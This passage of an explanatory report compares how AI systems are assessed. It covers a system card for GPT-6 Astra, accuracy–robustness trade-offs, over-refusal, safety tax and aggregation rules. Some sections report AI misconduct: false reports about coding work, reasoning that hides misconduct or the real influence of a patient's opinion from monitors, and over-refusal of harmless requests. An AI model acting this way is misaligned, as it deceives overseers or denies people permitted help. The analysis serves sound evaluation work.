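| 100% on ExploitBench | Preparedness | Functional correctness for a security tester, a hazard for everyone else |
| Refused 91.5% to 98.3% of jailbreak attacks, depending on the topic | Robustness | Safety under attack |
| 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians | Health | Functional correctness and safety in one score |
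| Fewer factual errors than Sol | Hallucinations | Functional correctness |
| Unintended outcomes in 3.0% of office tasks | Alignment | Safety, where money or property is at stake |
| A quarter of Sol's rate of false reports about coding work | Alignment | Transparency |
| A chain of thought that reveals less misconduct than Sol's | Monitorability | Transparency, but only for the developer |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the same ExploitBench score as an achievement, next to the model's results in mathematics. Both uses of the score are legitimate, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, but a reader who sees only the launch page would not learn that the score also counts as a warning.

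"Robustness" is probably the most misleading heading for readers used to the ISO/IEC definition. It covers whether the model keeps refusing under attack and whether hidden instructions can redirect it, but not whether its answers stay correct when a question contains typos or unusual wording. A hospital that reads that Astra is OpenAI's most robust model might easily assume that this includes handling typos and unusual wording.

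The card has no heading for transparency, although publishing it contributes to transparency. OpenAI discloses bad news, such as the decline in monitorability, and keeps a log of corrections. On 9 September it expanded its caveats about the alignment results, including a warning that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that most people are more likely to read, still presented Astra as better aligned than Sol without that warning. OpenAI has not published the internal report that gives the fullest account of the safeguards.

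### Which claims outsiders checked

OpenAI names five outside testers in the card. Their findings mostly match OpenAI's own, but they match least closely on the most important claims.

- Gray Swan found that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, recorded its highest score so far on virology troubleshooting, although Astra did no better than Sol on two other tests of biological knowledge.
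- Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.
- AISI and Apollo tested conduct, with the reservations described above.
- AISI also found that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, up from about 4 minutes for Sol. This leaves a monitor less to read, but AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

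Irregular's finding is interesting because OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets. The evidence that Astra can defeat them comes from OpenAI's own specialists. Relying on OpenAI's evidence is not much of a worry here, because the company had little to gain by overstating the danger of its model. Its reassuring claims need outside checks more, but the card has no outside test of the safeguards for users under 18, the office tasks, the replayed coding tasks or the conclusion that Astra is below the High level for improving AI.

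The outside testers also worked under OpenAI's conditions. Apollo had three days, and AISI did not have time to test monitoring on longer tasks where the model acts on its own. Each examined one part, and the card includes no outside assessment of whether the safeguards as a whole were good enough.

### The two kinds of assessment compared

| | Safety-critical system | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
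| Purpose | One defined use in a stated operational domain | Many uses, most of them chosen later by other people |
| Unit assessed | The whole system, with requirements for each component | Mainly the model, with or without its developer's safeguards |
| Source of hazards | Faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse within the domain | Wrong answers, users who intend harm, and the model's own unrequested actions |
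| Evidence | Hazard analysis, component and system tests, a safety case, data from the field | Harm benchmarks, adversarial testing, dangerous-capability and conduct tests, monitoring |
| Acceptance rule | Remaining risk is acceptable, often shown by numerical limits derived from hazards | Safeguards are sufficient for the model's level of capability, often supported by comparison with earlier models |
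| Assessor | The developer, plus an independent assessor under some standards | The developer, plus outside testers for some topics |

The acceptance rule is perhaps the biggest practical difference. The SMIRK team set a 7% limit for missed pedestrians and could fail it. OpenAI reports unintended outcomes in 3.0% of office tasks, compared with 8.0% for Sol, but the card gives no limit based on the damage such outcomes do. An improvement over the previous model doesn't show that the new one is safe enough, particularly if people trust it with more important work.

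### A general-purpose model that gives medical advice

Suppose a clinic wants to use Astra to answer parents' messages at night. Because the model now has a defined use, the clinic can list hazards and set requirements, as the makers of a safety-critical system would. Much of the developer's evidence helps the clinic choose a model, but little of it shows that the service is safe.

The results for medical knowledge carry over in part. HealthBench Professional scores answers against doctors' criteria, and OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers because they can gain points just by mentioning more. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, and longer ones lose 1.47 points for every additional 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, so its adjusted score is 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500, or 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score is 60.5.

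This adjustment can change which model scores higher. Before the adjustment, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the Astra family, scored 59.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1. GPT-6 Sol's answers were only half as long, so the adjustment puts it slightly ahead, at 60.8. A worried parent may well prefer the shorter answers, but most severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so the clinic should check what they leave out.

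HealthBench can also miss unsafe advice because it penalises such advice only if clinicians listed it in advance for the question, as Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. In their study, physicians judged 888 answers without such a list and without knowing which chatbot had written them. They found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots date from 2024 and only one physician judged the answers to each question, so these rates shouldn't be applied to Astra.

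The kinds of failure they looked for are still a good start for the clinic's hazard analysis. Patients ask short questions such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", which lack facts that an exam question would supply. A doctor would ask how old the baby is, because a fever above 38 °C in a baby under three months needs emergency care. Draelos and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to answer without asking. The clinic might therefore require the service to always ask the baby's age and to send parents to emergency care if a baby under three months has such a fever.

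No system card can show that the service meets this requirement. The clinic would have to test it with realistic conversations, in the languages its patients speak and with its own instructions to the model. If 300 randomly chosen conversations about young babies went well, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same rule as for failure-free driving. With 2,000 such messages a year, that would mean up to about 20 failures a year. The clinic would also have to find out whether parents follow the advice, and compare the results with those of the current arrangement, which might be a telephone line with a nurse or no help until morning.

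Evidence about the model's refusals and conduct applies to the clinic's helpline only if the clinic leaves the model and its safeguards unchanged. The Llama results suggest that if the clinic trains the model further on its own records, it should test again for harmful answers. If its software uses the interface that lacks misalignment monitoring, the clinic needs to add its own. The dangerous-capability results remain relevant either way. The model behind a parents' helpline can still attack computer systems, so the clinic shouldn't give it more access than the helpline needs.

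Staff who review the conversations can't rely fully on the model's reasoning either. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. Its final answers, however, mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The clinic could test for this by sending the same symptoms twice, adding in one message that the parent is sure it's nothing serious, and checking whether the advice changes.

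## What happens to the other dimensions when one is improved?

Improving one dimension often makes another worse, but much of the measured loss comes from the training methods and has shrunk as those methods improved. Some conflicts come from the task itself and will probably remain. In a few experiments, both dimensions improved.

To measure how improving one dimension affects the others, researchers have to change one thing and test the rest before and after. The SMIRK team did this by testing their detector with and without its monitor. The monitor reduced false detections but increased missed pedestrians. Correlations across finished models can't show these effects because the models differ in many ways.

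### A task in which accuracy limits robustness

Developers make image classifiers robust against attack mainly by adversarial training. At each step, they search for the small change to a training image that most increases the model's error, then train the model to classify the changed image correctly. This often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a simple task in which this loss is unavoidable.

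In this task, a classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1, from d + 1 numbers. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so each is only very weakly correlated with y.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first clue alone gives 95% accuracy. The average of the weak clues has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues.

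An attacker who can shift every number by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03y to −0.03y, so that they point to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The first clue keeps its sign, because the attack can only reduce it from 1 to 0.94.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

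δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, or 19%.

This follows from counting errors over 10,000 inputs, about 500 of which have a wrong first clue. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the first clue in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%. Under attack, the other 9,500 inputs have a correct first clue and misleading weak clues. They look exactly like inputs of the opposite label whose first clue is wrong, so the classifier again follows the first clue in at most 20% of cases and gets at most 1,900 right. The attack makes the remaining 500 inputs look like ordinary examples of the wrong label. A classifier that makes all 100 of its errors by following a wrong first clue labels ordinary examples correctly, so it gets all 500 of these wrong, and its total is at most 1,900 correct out of 10,000.

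A classifier that uses only the first clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Giving up four points of accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. The conflict comes from how the task generates the numbers, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict depends on examples with different labels having nearly the same input values. They checked for this overlap in four sets of real images, measuring the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. The other three sets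 were also well separated, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when classes are separated in this way. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives the same answer. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the size of the attack. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on such images comes from current training methods, not from the task.

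This is a good reply to anyone who applies the theorem directly to photographs, but it proves less than it seems to. Two photographs count as far apart if a single pixel differs a lot, which is true of almost any two. An unseen picture of a cat could still lie close to a picture of a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite set of images cannot guarantee the result for all images of that kind.

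A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of invented two-label tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning method can reach 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them. But every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing. In every task, one fragile number reveals the label, while the rule linking the robust clues to the label changes from task to task. A learner can therefore reach 100% ordinary accuracy from the fragile number without discovering the rule.

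Some evidence also suggests that accuracy under attack has a limit on real photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and they predict that further scaling would level off at about 90%. In a small study, human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. Part of the remaining gap may therefore be a fault in the test, since a classifier shouldn't have to label an image "cat" when it no longer looks like one. This also makes it doubtful that the true classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest.

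### What robust training costs in practice

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training had 93.81% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. At these rates, the standard classifier is more accurate overall unless attackers alter more than about 19% of the images. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car rarely meets a manipulated street sign, so its designer may be tempted to skip robust training.

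*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into natural error, the share of images it gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right until an attacker changes them. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, natural error is 16.49% and boundary error is 40.00%, for a total of 56.49%. The paper's method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give to stability under small changes.

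Putting more weight on robustness can lower ordinary accuracy without making a model more robust. When Yang and colleagues doubled the weight from 3 to 6 on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%, and accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 82.28% to 82.13%.

Some changes improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised a small network's accuracy under attack from 59.83% to 97.21% and its ordinary accuracy from 99.20% to 99.31%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it once there were enough. Yang and colleagues combined TRADES with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too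 much on any of them. On photographs of house numbers, this raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%.

These networks are old, and later ones do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust classifiers with standard ones. The table shows the most robust classifier on each test, and the average loss for robust classifiers that could be matched with a standard classifier of exactly the same architecture.

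| Test | Best standard accuracy | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel changed by up to 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, small total change to the image | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
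| ImageNet, each pixel changed by up to 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

No robust classifier was as accurate as the best standard one, though two were each about 0.4 points more accurate than a standard classifier of the same or similar architecture. Robust ImageNet classifiers published in 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate than the best standard classifier of the time. For those published in 2024, the gap had narrowed to about 14 points.

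Bunzel compared finished models that differed in more than their robust training, so his figures are weaker evidence of causation than Yang and colleagues' experiments. His data also include no robust models from after 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a more recent experiment. An add-on raised a small CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy across several attacks by 4.99 points but modestly lowered its accuracy on ordinary images.

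Training a model to withstand one kind of change may not help it withstand another. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning made classifiers better at handling structural changes to images but not changes in colour. For the braking car, training against printed patterns might therefore help little in the orange light of a low sun.

Tsipras and colleagues also reported a gain in something close to transparency. The pixels that most affected a robust classifier's answer matched what people see in the picture better than those that most affected a standard classifier's answer, so its decisions might be easier to explain. That gain now looks less general, because *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers and then 17 more, and robustness did not guarantee that a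 classifier sorts images as people do.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is called over-refusal. For example, if a programmer asks how to kill a process, meaning how to stop a program, the model may refuse to answer because the question contains the word "kill".

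XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse safe requests. XSTest has 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. OR-Bench uses a much larger set of prompts.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured over-refusal before and after safety training in a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They rewarded the model for recognising harmful intent as it reasoned, keeping its reasoning and answer harmless and consistent with each other, and offering useful advice when it refused. In a second version of the training, they added harmless requests and rewarded the model for answering them.

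| Version of the model | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OKTest | Refused on FalseReject | Average false refusals | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.67% | 51.68% |
| Trained without harmless requests | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.67% | 98.99% |
| Trained with harmless requests | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.33% | 96.05% |

Adding the harmless requests to the training data cut false refusals by 25 points and lowered safety by only 3 points, so more than half of the over-refusal came from leaving them out. But the model trained with them still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as the original model. It did worst on FalseReject, even though its harmless training examples came from the same source.

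The rates would be much lower for everyday requests, because these tests consist of prompts that look dangerous. The rates also come from a small open model and may be quite different for commercial assistants.

False refusals can cause harm as well as inconvenience. In the NOHARM study, an imaginary medical adviser that did nothing could have caused more severe harm than any of the models. A model that refuses to tell a father whether his child has swallowed too much paracetamol may be following its safety training, but the refusal could endanger the child.

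### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning accuracy, and the loss can be very large if the training is crude. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals included a short, fixed thought, and the other included a long chain of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on school and competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

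| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on refusals with a short thought | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. It probably learned to keep its reasoning short because it trained on 1,000 identical short thoughts. Training on the longer refusals lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

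Safety training can lower a model's performance without making it safer. LIMO, another model that Huang and colleagues tested, lost 8 points on the science questions after training with the longer refusals, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

This study also uses a very broad definition of "harmful". It includes asking what the "f word" is in Spanish, which many people would consider harmless. Some of the measured gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal. The training was much simpler than a large developer's would be. It took about ten minutes and included no reasoning problems to help the model maintain its reasoning ability.

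Later methods have reduced the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers keep the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training, while others write better training examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods available at the time still left a slight loss.

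Sun and colleagues mix reasoning problems into the safety training and correct each training step. Let gₛ be the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, and gᵣ the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, and the method replaces gₛ with

gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩/‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ.

In a model with only two parameters, reasoning might improve when the first goes up, so gᵣ is (1, 0). Safety might improve most when the first goes down by 1 and the second goes up by 2, so gₛ is (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, and the corrected step is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). This step still makes the model safer by raising the second parameter, and it leaves the first unchanged.

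With this method, the small DeepSeek model's average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while its average score for reasoning and knowledge fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. In a model twice the size, the reasoning and knowledge average rose slightly, from 73.35 to 73.84. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only small training steps, and the score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.76% to 33.73% despite the nearly steady average. The correction contributed only part of the result. Without it, the small model scored about 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and about 1 point lower on that programming test.

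A more serious problem is that these safety scores match the version that refused 47.67% of the harmless requests, and the main results don't include reasoning scores for the gentler version. Training can therefore preserve a model's ability to solve problems while making it much less willing to help, which a developer who measured only reasoning would miss.

Large developers evidently avoid losses of the size that Huang and colleagues found. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both medical answers and most conduct tests. This doesn't show that Astra's safety training caused no losses, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two models.

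### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Over-refusal happens partly because developers have trained models to choose between full help and none. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced this choice in training GPT-5. A grader scores each response for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

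r = h × s.

Suppose somebody asks a chemistry question whose answer could help a student or a poisoner. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without quantities might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that. Helpfulness includes suggesting a safe alternative, so a necessary refusal that suggests one can still earn a decent reward.

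OpenAI tested the change by training two models that differed only in this part of their safety training. The researchers gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and collected four responses to each. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. A comparison of GPT-5 with an older model, o3, showed a similar pattern, though those two differ in many other ways.

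This is the clearest evidence that a better method can improve safety and usefulness together, because the researchers held everything else constant. However, OpenAI was testing its own method on models from 2025. It also averaged helpfulness only over responses it had judged safe, so if one model responds safely to more of the difficult requests, the two models' averages cover different sets of requests.

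The new training also leaves some of the conflict in place. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a detailed question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The older o3 answered it in full, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the technical details, explained where professionals can find them and offered to help with a checklist. This is sensible if the person might be building a bomb, but a licensed pyrotechnician gets less help than o3 would have given her. As long as the model can't tell these two people apart, it can't give details to one and withhold them from the other.

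### Harmless training that weakens safety

Developers can also make a model less safe without intending to. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Two other reasoning models built on the same base reached 50.7% and 29.5%. The later safety training therefore partly repaired this damage, so a comparison that starts after the reasoning training overstates the overall gain in safety.

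Medical training improved one small general model's correctness but made it slightly less safe. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's medical versions of the model. They rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 (a strict refusal) to 5, and counted 3 or above as a policy violation. On requests written from a doctor's point of view, the general model scored 1.46 and the version with the most medical training scored 1.99. That version also complied with 12.1% more of the prompts in a jailbreak test, but over 10% more of its sentences were supported by its source documents.

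Corbeil and colleagues call the change in harmfulness minimal because the average stayed below 2. But an average of 2 can result whether every response was a cautious partial answer or three quarters were strict refusals and a quarter were as harmful as possible. The share of responses scoring 3 or above would be more useful to a hospital.

The effect also depends on who is asking. Med42, a medical version of Llama 3, was more harmful than Llama 3 on doctors' requests (1.82 against 1.57) but less harmful on patients' requests (2.0 against 2.2). Corbeil and colleagues suggest that medical knowledge helps a model avoid bad advice and misinformation. The MedHarm results were similarly mixed, with one medical version of Llama far less safe than another.

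### Explanations that persuade people to accept wrong advice

Experiments have mostly failed to find that explanations help users notice when a system is wrong, though people often expect them to. Some have found that explanations make users less likely to notice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than without it, but explaining the advice did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

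In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

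Both experiments used simpler systems than today's chat assistants, but a newer experiment with a language model found the same basic effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A link that the reader can check may therefore be safer than a fluent explanation.

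Whether greater acceptance makes a system more dangerous depends on how often the advice is right and how much damage a wrong answer does. Suppose an assistant is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 85% for right and wrong advice alike. People then accept 135 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. The explanations do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as accepting a correct one is good. That could easily be true of drug doses but is unlikely for film recommendations. The physicians in the study described earlier lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so a persuasive explanation might even have helped them.

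### What disclosure gives away

Transparency can conflict with security because attackers can also use the information. The detector in the earlier proof example reports a pedestrian whenever 2a − b is above zero. An assessor can check this formula, but an attacker can also see from it that darkening pixel a and brightening pixel b would help hide a pedestrian. If he could only observe the score for images of his choice, he would need one test per pixel to work out the weights, plus one more if the formula includes a constant. An explanation that lists the weights makes those tests unnecessary.

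Explanations can also compromise the privacy of people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that some explanations help an outsider work out whether a person's record was used in training. That fact alone is sensitive if the model was trained on patients at an HIV clinic. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, accordingly treat transparency and privacy as a trade-off.

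Safety and transparency can also conflict in reasoning models. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a malicious request in its final answer after setting out harmful details in its reasoning. On one test, 94.63% of the final answers from DeepSeek's largest R1 model were safe, but its reasoning passed the safety check in only 37.98% of cases. Sun and colleagues' training method raised the second figure to 72.99%. A company that shows users the full reasoning for transparency may therefore expose harmful details that the final answer leaves out. Training the model to reason harmlessly reduces this risk, but it might also teach the model to hide signs of misconduct that a monitor needs to see.

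Disclosure can improve safety and correctness when outsiders find a defect and report it. Tsipras and colleagues note that other researchers showed many early methods for robust training to be ineffective. They could do this because the inventors had published how the methods worked. Yang and colleagues found an image that appeared twice, with different labels, in a public set of house numbers. Outsiders could not have found it in a private set. Readers can see the looser limit in SMIRK's results only because the team published its safety case.

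Disclosure to a limited audience can reduce the conflict, because different people need different information about a system. An independent assessor may need the weights, the training data and the full reasoning, while a driver needs to know that the car can't see pedestrians in fog. Restricted access is less helpful to outsiders looking for defects that the developer and its chosen assessor have missed, because the developer can't always tell these outsiders from attackers.

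### Which conflicts better methods can remove

A conflict between two dimensions comes from the problem itself if no system with the same information could do well on both. It comes from the method if a different way of training or informing people would reduce it.

| Change | Effect | Kind | What later work has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a classifier robust in Tsipras and colleagues' task | Loses accuracy | Conflict from the problem | Nothing can, because the theorem covers every classifier |
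| Making a photograph classifier robust | Loses accuracy | Probably mostly from the method | A smaller loss, but still several points |
| Training a model on refusals | Loses reasoning ability | From the method | Almost no average loss in the developers' own tests |
| Training a model on harmful requests only | Refuses harmless requests | Mostly from the method | Fewer than half as many false refusals |
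| Withholding details that could do harm | Gives honest users less help | From the problem, if the model can't tell users apart | More help short of the dangerous details |
| Training for reasoning or medicine | Can weaken refusals | From the method | Some versions stay about as safe |
| Adding explanations | People accept more wrong advice | Mostly from the method | Sources reduce reliance on wrong answers |
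| Publishing how a system works | Helps attackers | From the problem, if the public needs the same information | Separate access for assessors |
| Adding dropout to robust training | Improves accuracy and robustness | Mutual gain | Shown on small image sets |
| Rewarding safe and helpful answers | Improves safety and usefulness | Mutual gain | Shown on OpenAI models from 2025 |

Photograph classifiers are the least certain case. Eight years after the theorem, making them more robust still makes them less accurate on every major benchmark, although nobody has proved that it must. This loss of accuracy is shrinking, which suggests that training methods cause much of it. But if attacks really do make some pictures unrecognisable even to people, better training will never recover all the accuracy lost under attack.

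## How are separate results turned into one decision?

An assessor can combine separate results by taking a weighted average, setting a minimum score for every dimension, putting safety first and comparing the rest afterwards, or writing an argument without a total score. These methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. For a system that can hurt people, minimum scores backed by a written argument seem best, mainly because an average lets good results on other dimensions make up for a dangerous one.

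### Four rules for the same scores

Suppose a manufacturer has two versions of the braking car and can release only one. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| | Correctness | Robustness | Transparency | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.838 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

The safety score is the share of the 20 tested hazards under which the car stayed within safe limits. A failed 8 and scored 60%, while B failed 3 and scored 85%.

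A has the higher average, so a manufacturer who goes by the average releases A. Its leads in the other three dimensions add up to 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 it loses on safety. In the average, A's better manual and more accurate detector outweigh its five additional failed hazards.

A small change in the weights reverses this result. If safety has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, A scores 0.917 − 0.317w and B scores 0.817 + 0.033w. B scores higher when w is above 2/7 (about 29%). An assessor who weights safety at 25% would therefore release A, while one who weights it at 30% would release B.

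The scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the assessor decides that a car that fails half of its hazards should score 0 for safety instead of 0.5, and stretches the scale to match. A's safety score drops to 0.20 and B's to 0.70. With equal weights, B now wins by 0.788 to 0.738, although neither car has changed. Multiplying the four original scores and taking the fourth root penalises low scores more than adding them does, but here it gives 0.824 for A and 0.825 for B, practically a tie.

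A minimum score, or floor, of 0.80 for every dimension rules out A because of its safety score. B barely passes. If its robustness and transparency scores each came from 200 independent pass-or-fail tests, and both true values were exactly 0.80, B would pass both floors only about 30% of the time. A stricter assessor would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the floor, and B would then fail too. Floors can reject every candidate, whereas an average always produces a winner. But floors don't help the manufacturer choose between two cars that both pass.

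A strict way to put safety first is to choose the safer car and use the other scores only to break ties. This rule selects B, but it would also select a car with a safety score of 0.86 and a correctness score of 0.10. A milder rule requires every car to reach a minimum safety score, and the assessor then compares the other scores. If engineers raised A's safety score to 0.80, the strict rule would still select B, but the milder rule would select A because it scores higher on everything else.

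The last option is to write an argument, as in a safety case, and give no total. The assessor must then examine which hazards each car failed. If A's eight failures were all needless stops on an empty road, and B's three all involved children, she might reasonably release A despite its safety score. A formula using only the four scores couldn't take that difference into account. But another assessor might write an equally fluent argument for B, and a manufacturer who wants to sell A will find someone to argue for it.

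| Rule | Decision | What it assumes about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | Release A | A large enough gain elsewhere makes up for any loss of safety |
| Floor of 0.80 for each dimension | Release B | No gain makes up for a score below the floor, and differences above it don't matter |
| Safety first, strict version | Release B | The smallest difference in safety outweighs any difference elsewhere |
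| Safety floor of 0.80, then the rest | Release B | Safety can't be traded below the floor but can be traded above it |
| Written argument | Depends on the failed hazards | An assessor can compare particular harms and give reasons that others can check |

### When the mean risk and the maximum risk disagree

The same problem comes up within safety, because a system has many risks and the assessor may want one figure for all of them. ISO/IEC's draft of 25023 includes both a mean and a maximum, which rank two systems differently when one has a few large risks and the other has many moderate ones.

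Suppose assessors estimate the expected harm in ten scenarios for two other cars, C and D. The expected harm for C is 20 in one scenario and 1 in each of the other nine, while for D it is 4 in each of the ten.

| | Mean | Maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.9 | 20 | 29 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 40 |

C is better by the mean and D by the maximum. An assessor who uses the mean assumes that harms to different people add up, so lower risks to everyone else can offset a high risk to one group. If the numbers measure expected harm and the scenarios cover everything, choosing C means less harm overall. An assessor who uses the maximum assumes that nobody should bear a very high risk for the benefit of others. The choice between the two would have mattered for the road worker whom SMIRK's monitor kept rejecting.

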